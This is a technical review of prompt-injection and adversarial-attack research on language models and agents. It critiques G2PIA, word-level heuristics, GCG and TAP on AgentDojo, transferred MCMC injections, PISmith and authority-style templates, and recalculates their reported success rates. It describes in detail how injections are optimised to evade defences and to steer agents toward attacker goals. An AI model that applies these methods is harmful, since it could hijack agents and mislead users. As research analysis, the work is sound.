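With a single question, the average embedding is that question's own embedding, so S is zero and the attack vector stays at its starting point. With two questions, S covers one direction, and both attack vectors must stay on the line through the two embeddings. If one question was about a cobbler and the other about a shirt, the algorithm could move the cobbler question only towards the shirt question or directly away from it. With 300 questions, the attack vectors can move only in directions in which the test questions differ from one another. The attack on a given question therefore depends on which other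 questions are in the batch, although the target answers each one separately.

A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S, which gives every direction some variance. Another is to reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions before estimating anything. Either would make S invertible, but S would still describe the questions, not the target's answers.

The impossible size of 300 × 300 for S also appears in the published version. Zhang and colleagues use n for both the length of a vector and the number of questions, which may explain the error. Multiplying the table of differences by its transpose in the wrong order would also produce a matrix of that size, but it would compare questions with one another instead of measuring variation across the embedding. The size could also be a misprint, but the missing directions would still be a problem.

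### From a vector back to text

BERT can't turn a vector back into text, so the attack picks the text closest to z from a set of candidates. Zhang and colleagues generate the candidates in two ways.

The synonym version again takes the first subject, verb and object, but replaces the subject too. It tries every combination of synonyms, so five options for each word would give 125 candidates. It has no equivalent of G2PIA's word2vec threshold, because Zhang and colleagues assume that synonyms preserve the meaning.

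This assumption can fail even with a perfect synonym. If the opening sentence said that a shoemaker could mend 3 pairs in an hour, but the rest of the question still referred to the cobbler, a reader might reasonably think they were two people. The question would then have no answer, because it would not give the cobbler's mending speed. An attack that changed every mention of the cobbler would avoid this.

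The misleading-sentence version starts from a public collection of jailbreak prompts. It inserts the question's subject into a template, asks a helper model to adapt the wording to the context, and puts the result before the question. The helper, another version of GPT-4 Turbo, is again one of the targets. In the examples, the added text contains instructions on how the model should behave or what character it should play. This doesn't change the cobbler's timetable, so the label of 105 is more likely to still be correct than with the office sentence. One of the three example successes lists the model's answer as "None", which suggests that a failure to answer also counts as a success.

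Even after the helper adapts them, the templates are still largely handwritten instructions, which Zhang and colleagues say their approach avoids. This version therefore combines a heuristic attack with a selection rule based on the KL objective, and any success could come from the templates alone.

The selection rule works poorly if S shrinks. As z approaches the original question, the candidate closest to z becomes the one whose embedding differs least from the question's. The attack would then choose the mildest synonym swap or the least disruptive sentence, even though it is meant to change the model's output as much as possible. Comparing the chosen candidates with random ones from the same set would show whether the estimated vector helps.

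## Results against word-level heuristics on the models of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested G2PIA on four OpenAI models and the three chat versions of Llama 2, using 300 randomly chosen questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), SQuAD2.0 (questions about Wikipedia passages), and a web-based QA set (mostly from online forums). The table gives the ASR in percent.

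| Target model | GSM8K | Web-based QA | SQuAD2.0 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 48.47 | 57.19 | 79.50 | 44.87 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 47.60 | 42.42 | 81.46 | 29.72 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 45.48 | 37.12 | 72.58 | 32.00 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 43.81 | 32.80 | 69.34 | 26.49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.69 | 49.10 | 52.13 | 33.90 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.33 | 38.40 | 44.33 | 36.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.36 | 31.47 | 56.31 | 24.14 |

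With one added sentence, every model lost at least 24% of its correct answers on every dataset. SQuAD2.0 was the easiest dataset to attack for all seven models. Three of the 28 attack success rates (ASRs) differ by more than two percentage points from what the printed accuracies imply. The largest gap is for gpt-3.5-turbo on MATH, where accuracy fell from 21.33% to 15.99%. That drop implies an ASR of 25.0%, but the reported ASR is 29.72%.

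Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models are easier to disturb, but on GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 all three Llama models had a lower ASR than any of the OpenAI models. The clean accuracies on MATH are also strange. Llama 2 7B scored 79.33% and Llama 2 70B 94.67%, while gpt-4-0125-preview scored 44.64%. Llama 2 7B scored only 44.87% on the much easier GSM8K. The two families seem unlikely to have answered the same MATH questions under the same scoring, so comparisons between them on that dataset are unreliable.

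### The six heuristics

Zhang and colleagues compare G2PIA with six older attacks that Zhu, Wang and colleagues adapted to test language models in *PromptBench* (2023). The examples below show how each attack changed an instruction to "calculate the answer" to a mathematics problem.

| Attack | What it does | Example | How it queries the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | Swaps in words that BERT predicts from the context | "answer" becomes "sum" | Ranks the words, then tries replacements |
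| TextFooler | Swaps in near-synonyms | "answer" becomes "address" | Ranks the words, then tries replacements |
| DeepWordBug | Adds typing errors | "answer" becomes "answex" | Ranks the words, then tries misspellings |
| TextBugger | Makes small changes to the letters in a word | "answer" becomes "answers" | Ranks the words, then tries changes |
| CheckList | Appends ten random letters and digits | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | Tries 50 strings and keeps the most damaging |
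| Stress Test | Appends a pointless phrase | adds "and false is not true" | Tries a few phrases and keeps the most damaging |

The first four attacks rank the words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the target's accuracy falls. They then try changes to the words, from most to least important, until the attack succeeds or no options remain.

All six attacks query the target in the version that Zhu and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues label CheckList and Stress Test query-free, which would fit an attacker who appended a random string without testing it.

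### The published comparison

Zhang and colleagues report the following ASRs for "ChatGPT-3.5".

| Attack | Their query label | SQuAD2.0 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | Dependent | 65.33 | 33.46 |
| DeepWordBug | Dependent | 6.72 | 16.83 |
| TextFooler | Dependent | 78.59 | 26.02 |
| TextBugger | Both | 16.08 | 18.31 |
| Stress Test | Free | 1.78 | 8.15 |
| CheckList | Free | 3.64 | 23.41 |
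| G2PIA | Free | 79.50 | 44.87 |

G2PIA ranks first on both datasets, narrowly ahead of TextFooler on SQuAD2.0 and 11 points ahead of BertAttack on MATH. If the comparison is sound, G2PIA did at least as well without querying its target as attacks that query it many times.

However, the G2PIA row repeats the figures for text-davinci-003 exactly, including the accuracies, and text-davinci-003 is an older OpenAI model than gpt-3.5-turbo. With the gpt-3.5-turbo figures, G2PIA would have a slightly larger lead on SQuAD2.0, with an ASR of 81.46%. On MATH, it would fall behind BertAttack's 33.46%, with an ASR of 29.72% as printed or 25.0% as recalculated. The comparison is fair in this respect only if the six heuristics were also tested on text-davinci-003. The name "ChatGPT-3.5" does not make clear whether they were, and the ChatGPT that Zhu and colleagues attacked was the chat model.

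Zhang and colleagues also compare G2PIA with an earlier attack designed for mathematics problems. They set that attack's ASR of 41.15% on GSM8K against G2PIA's 44.87% on MATH. They should have used G2PIA's GSM8K result for the same model, 48.47%, which would also have favored G2PIA more.

### Are the leads larger than chance?

With only a few hundred questions, two equally good attacks will usually get somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For an ASR of p, measured on n questions that the model had answered correctly, it is

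√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Suppose every attack ran on 300 questions. On SQuAD2.0 the clean accuracy was 68.30% for G2PIA and 72.87% for TextFooler, or about 205 and 219 correct answers. The standard errors are then

G2PIA: √(0.795 × 0.205 / 205) = 0.028
TextFooler: √(0.786 × 0.214 / 219) = 0.028

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two attacks' squared standard errors, or 4.0 percentage points. G2PIA leads by 0.9 points, so the two attacks are effectively tied.

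The MATH lead looks more convincing but rests on far fewer questions, because the model answered only about a fifth of them correctly before the attack. That leaves 64 questions for G2PIA and 67 for BertAttack:

G2PIA: √(0.449 × 0.551 / 64) = 0.062
BertAttack: √(0.335 × 0.665 / 67) = 0.058

G2PIA's lead of 11.4 points has a standard error of 8.5 points, so it is 1.3 standard errors above zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to 28 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for G2PIA and with a small one for BertAttack. At the same rates, about 640 questions would have been enough to make the lead significant.

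These calculations treat the two samples as independent. If both attacks used the same questions, a paired test could be more sensitive, but it would need the result for each question to find those where only one attack succeeded. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because many of the printed accuracies don't give a whole number of questions out of 300 (72.12% of 300 is 216.4). Some figures may average several runs, which would reduce the error somewhat. If the heuristics ran on the smaller samples that Zhu and colleagues used, 200 questions for SQuAD2.0 and 160 for mathematics, the standard errors rise to 4.4 and 10.1 points.

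On SQuAD2.0, G2PIA leads the two attacks labelled query-free, CheckList and Stress Test, by more than 75 points. But those attacks add gibberish or an empty phrase, which a model can easily ignore. G2PIA's lead suggests that a fluent sentence about the subject does more damage than an obviously irrelevant one, whatever objective the attacker used to choose it.

### Altering the instruction or the question

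Zhu and colleagues divide the model's input into an instruction, such as "calculate the answer to the following problem", and the problem itself. Their attacks change only the instruction. For an instruction P, they look for the change δ that maximises the total loss over all the questions x in a dataset and their correct answers y:

Σ loss( model(P + δ, x), y ).

One altered instruction therefore has to work on every question. G2PIA leaves the instruction alone and writes a new sentence for each question.

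Zhang and colleagues cite the benchmark for these heuristics but don't say whether they used them in this form. In a footnote to the follow-up, they say they used the benchmark's data. OpenCompass' *Prompt Attack*, a guide to running the same attacks in another evaluation toolkit, also describes them as a test of the instruction. If the heuristics in the table attacked the instruction, the comparison is between two different kinds of attack.

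Neither G2PIA nor the word-level heuristics have an overall advantage. G2PIA can tailor its text to each question, for example by reusing the question's subject. The heuristics have to find one wording that leads to wrong answers on many questions, but they can test wordings on the target model. Zhu and colleagues needed an average of 100 passes over the whole dataset to produce a single altered instruction. A bad instruction can also spoil every answer, since someone asked to calculate "the address to the following problem" might misunderstand the task before reading any of the problems.

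This also makes the heuristic scores less certain than their standard errors suggest. If one altered instruction determines the result on all 200 or 300 questions, that result depends heavily on which instruction the search started from. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, TextFooler reduced performance on SQuAD2.0 by 25% on average, but the standard deviation across models and instructions was 29 percentage points, and adding more questions would not remove that variation.

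The datasets and the scoring may differ as well. The mathematics problems in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark come from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, not from MATH. On SQuAD2.0 they use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the correct one. They then calculate the drop with the same formula as ASR, so the result could be mistaken for the share of questions turned wrong. On their mathematics problems, TextFooler cut performance by 49% on average, more than the 44.87% that Zhang and colleagues report for G2PIA on MATH. Because the problems and models differ, this doesn't show that TextFooler is the stronger attack, but it does show how much the ranking could depend on the test.

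Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their alterations kept the meaning by showing five volunteers 100 altered instructions alongside the originals. The volunteers accepted at least 85% of those from each type of attack they judged, but their standard was generous enough to pass "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with". Excluding the rejected instructions reduced TextFooler's average effect on mathematics from 49% to 45%. G2PIA's results have no such correction.

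It would be fairer to compare a query-free attack with a word-level attack developed on a surrogate model, which Zhu and colleagues also tested. When they ran BertAttack directly on ChatGPT, it reduced performance by an average of 34% across their datasets. Instructions altered to mislead Flan-T5-large, a much smaller open model from Google, still reduced ChatGPT's performance by 18%, and those altered to mislead UL2, another open Google model, reduced it by 15%. The transferred attacks therefore had about half the effect without any queries to ChatGPT. Running G2PIA and these attacks on the same questions would compare a stated objective with a heuristic under the same limits on access.

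### What the ablations support

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on gpt-3.5-turbo with two variants of G2PIA to see how much individual parts of the method contribute. One puts the sentence at a random position, and the other randomly replaces the subject, verb and object with synonyms.

| Version | GSM8K | Web-based QA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.60 | 42.42 |
| Random position | 29.18 | 14.20 |
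| Random replacement of words | 18.33 | 11.49 |

On GSM8K, the full method outperforms the random-position version by 18.4 points, four times the standard error of the difference (4.6 points on 300 questions). Random word replacement does even worse. Unlike the leads over TextFooler and BertAttack, these differences are too large to put down to chance, and they come from the same model and the same dataset. They are good evidence that the details of G2PIA matter.

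The position result conflicts with the paper's appendix, where Zhang and colleagues say that the sentence's position makes very little difference. Their only evidence there is the cobbler question, which can't outweigh an 18-point difference over 300 questions. More likely, part of G2PIA's success comes from placing its sentence at the end, and nothing in the KL derivation concerns position.

Neither ablation removes the cosine rule, the part of G2PIA that is supposed to come from the KL objective. The parameter sweep, also on GSM8K with gpt-3.5-turbo, comes closest to testing it. Zhang and colleagues vary the target cosine g in the middle column below, keeping the limit on word distance at 0.2, and vary that limit in the last column, keeping g at 0.5.

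| Value | ASR with this target cosine | ASR with this word-distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.82 | 47.60 |
| 0.2 | 29.67 | 46.35 |
| 0.3 | 36.58 | 41.53 |
| 0.4 | 41.89 | 37.38 |
| 0.5 | 46.35 | 35.17 |
| 0.6 | 42.64 | 29.53 |
| 0.7 | 41.98 | 28.71 |
| 0.8 | 38.32 | 24.43 |
| 0.9 | 39.64 | 21.56 |

The ASR rises from 25.82% at a cosine of 0.1 to 46.35% at 0.5, a difference of 4.6 standard errors, so sentences that have little in common with the question do seem to be weaker. The figure of 29.67% for a cosine of 0.2 is doubtful because the printed accuracy implies an ASR of 17.2%, but this hardly affects the trend.

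The fall above 0.5 is much less certain. ASR is 6.7 points lower at 0.9 than at 0.5, with a standard error of 4.7. The score at 0.5 may also be a little too high, because it is the highest of nine noisy scores. A peak at 0.5 fits the data, but an ASR that rises until about 0.4 and then stays roughly level fits equally well.

Either pattern is hard to reconcile with an objective that favours distance. If all directions count equally and the vectors have a fixed length, a lower cosine means a greater distance and a larger predicted divergence, yet the lowest cosines gave the worst results. Zhang and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation for the word-distance results, which is that the model treats text too far from the question as noise and ignores it.

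In the word-distance column, G2PIA's ASR fell by more than half when the limit was loosened from 0.1 to 0.9. Loosening the limit only adds to the sentences the attacker may use, so if an attack maximised its objective, its best score on that objective could not get worse. G2PIA accepts the first sentence that passes its filters, so a looser limit mostly lets in less relevant words.

Invalid labels could explain part of this pattern too, because sentences close to a problem's subject are more likely to change its correct answer.

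The sweep also leaves it unclear which settings produced the main results. Zhang and colleagues give 0.2 and 0.5 as their defaults and describe this pair as the best, with an ASR of 46.35%. But a word-distance limit of 0.1 reached 47.60%, and the main result for gpt-3.5-turbo on GSM8K has the same ASR and accuracy under attack as that run. The difference is small, but Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings on this model and dataset, so the results for other models and datasets are better evidence of how G2PIA performs on new targets.

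### The missing control

A simple test of the cosine rule would be to run G2PIA without it. The attacker would give the helper model the same subject, verb, object and number, accept the first fluent sentence it wrote, and put that sentence at the end of the question. If this control had an ASR of 30%, the rule would be making the attack more successful, but if the ASR reached 45%, the success would come from the relevant sentence and the KL derivation would have contributed almost nothing.

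The sweep allows a rough guess at the control's score. The six ASRs for cosines from 0.4 to 0.9 average 41.8%. If unfiltered sentences were spread evenly over that range, the control would score about 42%, which is 4.5 points, or about one standard error, below the 46.35% at 0.5. If many unfiltered sentences had cosines below 0.3, the filter would help more. Counting how often the helper's first sentence failed the test would help settle this without any queries to the target.

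A second control could use a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject. Comparing it with the first control would show how much relevance matters, and comparing it with CheckList's random strings would show how much fluency matters. The published comparison changes relevance, fluency, position and the part of the input under attack at once.

Zhang and colleagues also test transfer between models and report that attacks from GPT-4 Turbo transfer best. For most attacks, good transfer means that text tuned to one model also misleads another. G2PIA never tunes its text to a target, so this result may have more to do with which model writes the most distracting sentences.

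### The follow-up's results

*Target-driven Attack* covers five models and eight datasets. In the comparison table, Zhang and colleagues test their synonym and misleading-sentence versions against the same six heuristics, again on "ChatGPT 3.5". The last column gives the average time in seconds.

| Attack | SQuAD2.0 | MATH | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 65.33 | 38.01 | 55.98 | 1.04 |
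| DeepWordBug | 7.70 | 33.11 | 67.01 | 1.18 |
| TextFooler | 78.08 | 35.27 | 68.74 | 2.80 |
| TextBugger | 16.08 | 33.96 | 32.40 | 1.57 |
| Stress Test | 0.70 | 45.24 | 54.78 | 2.84 |
| CheckList | 3.30 | 48.96 | 43.04 | 1.32 |
| Synonym version | 79.05 | 81.48 | 71.51 | 1.75 |
| Misleading-sentence version | 83.02 | 53.82 | 58.83 | 1.73 |

Zhang and colleagues say that both of their attacks achieve the best results on these datasets, but on GSM8K the misleading-sentence version is well behind TextFooler and DeepWordBug. The synonym version leads TextFooler by 1.0 point on SQuAD2.0 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, and the misleading-sentence version leads it by 4.9 points on SQuAD2.0. With 300 questions, each of these leads has a standard error of about 4 points, so none is significant.

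The only decisive lead is on MATH, where the synonym version scores 81.48%, over 30 points above the best heuristic. The heuristic figures in that column have an unexplained relationship to those in the G2PIA paper. The next table gives the target model's accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | G2PIA paper, MATH | Follow-up, MATH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 14.82 | 44.82 | 30 |
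| DeepWordBug | 18.36 | 48.36 | 30 |
| TextFooler | 16.80 | 46.80 | 30 |
| TextBugger | 17.75 | 47.75 | 30 |
| Stress Test | 19.59 | 39.59 | 20 |
| CheckList | 16.90 | 36.90 | 20 |

Each of the six accuracies rose by either 20.00 or 30.00 points. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, and *Target-driven Attack* does not explain it. The clean accuracy also rose, from about 22% to 72.30%. On SQuAD2.0, all six accuracies under attack are the same in both papers.

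The differences between the two papers change the ranking of attacks on MATH. Stress Test was the weakest in the G2PIA paper, with an ASR of 8.15%. In the follow-up it reaches 45.24% and overtakes BertAttack, whose accuracy figure rose by 30 points instead of 20. Until someone explains or repeats these measurements, readers can't use the MATH column to compare the new attacks with the old ones.

The follow-up also reports inconsistent results for the synonym version. In its main results, the attack lowered the accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 on GSM8K from 77.82% to 42.36%, an ASR of 45.57%. In the comparison table, the clean accuracy is again 77.82%, but the accuracy under attack is 22.17%. According to a footnote, the comparison uses ChatGPT 3.5 instead. A different model could explain the lower accuracy under attack, but the identical clean accuracy would then be a coincidence. With an ASR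 of 45.57%, the synonym version would rank below four of the six heuristics.

The main results for the misleading-sentence version have a similar problem. Each of the five models has exactly the same accuracy under attack on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, as on GSM8K. The two datasets have nothing in common that would make this likely.

The new attacks are not clearly faster than the heuristics. Both take about 1.7 seconds, which is slower than four of the heuristics and faster than TextFooler and Stress Test. It isn't clear what the times measure, since Stress Test is the slowest even though it only appends a stock phrase. The times are also too short to include the 100 passes over a dataset that Zhu and colleagues needed for each altered instruction, unless that time is divided among many questions. A query-free attacker's main advantage, which these times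 don't measure, may be that the target's operator sees no failed attempts before the real attack arrives.

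## Query-free and query-using attacks on the models of 2025 and 2026

Besides the combinations that G2PIA and TextFooler represent, research from 2025 and 2026 covers attackers who use fixed text without testing it on the target and others who optimise their text and test it on the target.

| | Fixed rules | Optimised objective |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use the target | Templates sent unchanged | G2PIA; text optimised on a surrogate and then transferred |
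| Uses the target | Word-level heuristics; trying several templates and keeping the best | Search guided by a score; reinforcement learning |

These categories overlap in practice. A search often starts from handwritten strategies, so the objective only determines which of the resulting candidates to keep. Reinforcement learning needs many queries during training, but the trained attack model can then write injections for new inputs without further queries.

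Most of the newer attacks insert an instruction and are targeted.

### Gradient search and black-box search on agents

Hofer and colleagues compared two kinds of search on AgentDojo, the simulated environment for testing agents. They paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals in all four of its settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat), which gave 80 pairs.

One search uses GCG, which requires the target's weights. It places 15 adjustable tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then changes these tokens over 800 steps to make a chosen reply more likely.

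The other search, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), uses only what the agent says and does. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, writes candidate injections, and the smaller GPT-5-mini scores the agent's response to each one from 1 to 10. Responses score higher the closer the agent appears to get to the attacker's goal, so two failed injections can receive different scores. GPT-5 then uses the scores and responses to write new versions of the best candidates, for up to five rounds.

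Each search has a single-task version, tuned to one known task pair, and a universal version, which looks for wording that works with any goal. The table gives the ASR in percent on GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | 44.6 | 4.5 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2 | 4.7 |
| GCG, single-task | 23.0 | Below 1 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1 | Below 1 |

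GPT-5's weights are not public, so its GCG figures come from text optimised on small open models. On Qwen3-4B, stating the attacker's goal worked about 25% of the time in team chat, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two settings. The average was about 11%, so both searches did considerably better than an unoptimised instruction.

TAP did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B without access to the weights. It also took less time, at 0.6 hours per single-task run compared with 1.5. But the two attacks differ in their objective, their search method and the kind of text they produce, so the result doesn't show which difference led to TAP's advantage.

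In an ablation, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided suggestions with random tokens and left everything else unchanged. On the team-chat and office tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so gradients gave the attacker little or no advantage.

TAP's score often counts failed attacks as successes. GPT-5-mini never missed a real success, but only 52.3% of the Qwen3-4B responses and 29.4% of the GPT-5 responses that it counted as successes led to the attacker's action. The score is an inconsistent objective by Tramèr and colleagues' definition, but it still produced better attacks than GCG's loss.

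The model that writes the injections also matters. With the same objective and search budget, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the writer lowered universal TAP from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5.

Universal TAP succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs, and single-task TAP did so on about 14%. An "attempt" must include more than one run, because four runs with a success rate of 4.7% could succeed on at most 4 × 4.7 = 18.8% of the pairs. Hofer and colleagues ran each injection six times, which makes up to 24 runs per pair. An attacker who plants one injection for one user to encounter would succeed about one time in 20.

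GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting on the injection. The injections that worked tended to look like material the user's task required rather than attempts to override it. Universal TAP also failed completely on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which its training tasks did not include.

### Choosing the words of the target output

GCG needs a chosen reply y*. Hofer and colleagues tested two choices of y* on Qwen3-4B, using the same search method for both. One was the exact tool call that would carry out the attacker's goal, and the other was an ordinary sentence in which the agent says it will do what the attacker wants.

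Optimizing for the sentence worked better than optimizing for the tool call, with an ASR of about 13% compared with 5%. This is direct evidence that the choice of objective matters for prompt injection, and the better objective was further from what the attacker ultimately wants. A tool call contains brackets, quotation marks and parameter names that all add to the loss, so much of the search goes into getting the model to reproduce a particular format. Once an agent has agreed to do something, it can usually write the call itself.

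The sentences also avoid part of the problem Chen and colleagues raised about agreeable openings, because they name the action as well as contain agreement to it.

The advantage was smaller over four attempts. The sentence succeeded at least once on about 35% of task pairs and the tool call on about 30%, a difference of one pair if this test used 20 task pairs, as some of the other ablations did. The wording of y* may therefore affect how reliably an attack works more than how many task pairs it can succeed on.

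### Attacks transferred from a surrogate

Hofer and colleagues tested how well a surrogate can stand in for the target. They took GCG injections that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Model | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
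| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2 | Below 2 |

The injections kept much of their effect on a Qwen model almost 60 times as large but lost nearly all of it on most models from other developers. Transfer seems to depend more on similar training than on similar size.

These results cover only GCG, which produces strings of mostly meaningless tokens around the attacker's goal. Hofer and colleagues did not test whether TAP's readable injections transfer from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. They also used only one surrogate model, and text optimised on several models at once might transfer better.

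Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, optimise readable text on a surrogate model. Their objective comes from the surrogate's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text, rather than from the probability of a reply. They ran 20,000 combinations of injection and task through Qwen2.5-7B, recorded whether each injection worked, and trained a small classifier to predict success from the activations at layer 25.

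The attack starts with a handwritten injection and replaces one token at a time with a word that BERT suggests. The classifier gives each version an "energy",

E = −ln( e^f₀ + e^f₁ ),

where f₀ and f₁ are its raw outputs for failure and success. The search favours low energy, though it sometimes accepts a worse version so as not to get stuck, and it returns the lowest-energy text it has seen. It never queries the target.

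This formula is flawed because it treats f₀ and f₁ alike, so confident predictions of failure also produce low energy. If f₀ is 5 and f₁ is 0, the classifier gives the injection a 0.7% chance of success and the energy is −5.01. If f₀ is 0 and f₁ is 4, the chance is 98.2% but the energy is only −4.02. The search would choose the first injection, which the classifier predicts will fail. Using the predicted probability of success as the objective would avoid this.

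The energy may still work in practice. When Li and colleagues grouped injections by success rate, each group's average energy had a correlation of −0.979 with its success rate. But averaging hides the variation within each group, so the energy probably predicts the success of any single injection much less reliably.

The results suggest the same. The table compares the starting injections with the optimised ones on five tasks.

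| Target | Starting text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | 58.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 49.6%, about a third higher than the 37.0% for a set of prompts written by human experts. But their starting text, written by players of an online prompt injection game, already averaged 44.6%. Without the surrogate, optimisation raised the average only from 41.3% to 44.1%. The standard error of that 2.8-point difference is about 2.2 points, assuming the 250 trials per model are independent.

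Optimisation helped more on two tasks that the classifier had not seen, where the average rose from 20.7% to 36.6% overall and from 20.0% to 33.75% on GPT-4o-mini. A query-free objective can therefore improve on handwritten text, but this evidence comes from only two tasks.

### Templates against search and learned attacks

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed attack text with text found by search, using 13 datasets, including ones for question answering, summarisation and code completion. The attacker wants the reply to contain a phishing link, an advertisement, or a false claim that the user's access has ended or the system has failed. Another language model judges whether the reply contains such content.

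In their search, an attack model rewrites the injected instruction in ten different styles. If none works, it revises them, making the text less conspicuous if a defence caught it and more forceful if the target ignored it. The only measure of progress is whether the attack succeeded. The table gives the average ASR on Qwen3-4B with no defence and with three defences.

| Defence | Plain instruction | Combined template | Search |
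|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 11 | 4 | 86 |
| DataFilter | 37 | 22 | 58 |
| PromptGuard | 30 | 25 | 92 |

The combined template joins several stock injection tricks. It does better than a plain instruction when there is no defence but worse against all three defences, probably because they detect the stock phrases. Unlike a fixed template, the search can change its wording when a phrase fails.

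The comparison also favours the search because it can test dozens of candidates on each input and stop at the first success, while the template gets one try. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from better use of the feedback.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports success per attempt on the same 13 datasets. Its main target is Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions.

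| Attack | Average ASR per attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 4 |
| Combined template | 7 |
| TAP | 11 |
| PIArena's search | 21 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 5 |
| RL-Hammer | 48 |
| PISmith | 87 |

The last three attacks train the same small model on the same 100 examples. PISmith and standard reinforcement learning also share an objective, with a reward of 1 if the target completes the injected task and 0 otherwise. Their results differ (5% versus 87%) because they learn from that reward in different ways.

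As in *Learning to Inject*, standard reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group of injections that all fail. If one succeeds, the attack model soon repeats it and stops exploring. PISmith adds a bonus for varied output, which grows when successes are scarce, and gives rare successes up to about five times their usual weight. Removing the variety bonus reduced the ASR to 9%, and removing the extra weight reduced it to 57%.

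Yin and colleagues therefore deal with scarce successes by changing the training method, whereas Chen and colleagues added a comparison score to the reward.

The pattern is similar for agents. On AgentDojo, the best of six templates succeeded against GPT-5-nano 2% of the time, while PISmith succeeded 24% of the time. Training PISmith on a wider range of agent tasks raised its success rate to 52%. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that tests one decision at a time, static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5-nano, while PISmith succeeded in 95% of attempts.

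However, a good template can sometimes match an optimised attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) placed injections in long documents, such as research papers and email threads. It compared a new template, written as if by someone with authority over the task, with five older templates and two versions of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. All of these attacks succeeded every time on paper review and résumé screening, so they differed only on the other two tasks.

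| Task | Best older template | Authority template | Universal GCG | GCG for each document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email summary | 25 | 70 | 71 | 81 |
| Code review | 34 | 87 | 87 | 92 |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that optimisation beats heuristics clearly holds for the older templates, but their own template matches universal GCG without using the target. GCG tuned to each document beats that template by 11 points on email and 5 on code, though with 100 documents per task these leads are only 1.8 and 1.2 standard errors. Another table in the paper reports 97% and 94% for the same template on the same model and tasks, which would put it ahead of GCG.

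The authority template also succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-8B on paper review and résumé screening, although the combined template succeeded only 7% of the time against that model in *PISmith*. The documents and attacker goals differ, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. But a defence that resists one template may still fail against another. On GPT-5.6, a newer OpenAI model, the authority template's success rate averaged 61% across the four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack.

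### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

All of these attacks are targeted. The closest recent work to G2PIA is about irrelevant sentences in math problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a single irrelevant clause could lower accuracy by up to 65%, and looks for the parts of a model that cause the error.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant sentences mislead reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In its attack, CatAttack, GPT-4o rewrote problems until DeepSeek V3, a cheaper stand-in for the target, got them wrong. This worked on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved. The researchers then gave the 574 altered problems to the target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which answered 114 incorrectly.

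People then checked the 114 problems. Only 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, leaving about 55 successes, fewer than half of the apparent ones. The attack had included an automatic check that the meaning stayed the same. G2PIA has no such check, so its unchecked labels could contain a similar share of errors.

Rajeev and colleagues then selected three sentences that could follow any problem: some financial advice, a fact about cats and a question suggesting a wrong answer. At least one of the three made R1 answer incorrectly on 4.5% of 225 new problems, compared with an ordinary error rate of 1.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's output, the rates were 8.0% and about 2.8%.

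The paper describes this as a threefold increase, but the attack had three chances to cause an error. If a model makes independent mistakes 1.5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in three answers is 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same hard problems, so three unaltered tries would probably produce somewhat lower figures. Still, the combined rates are weak evidence that the sentences caused errors.

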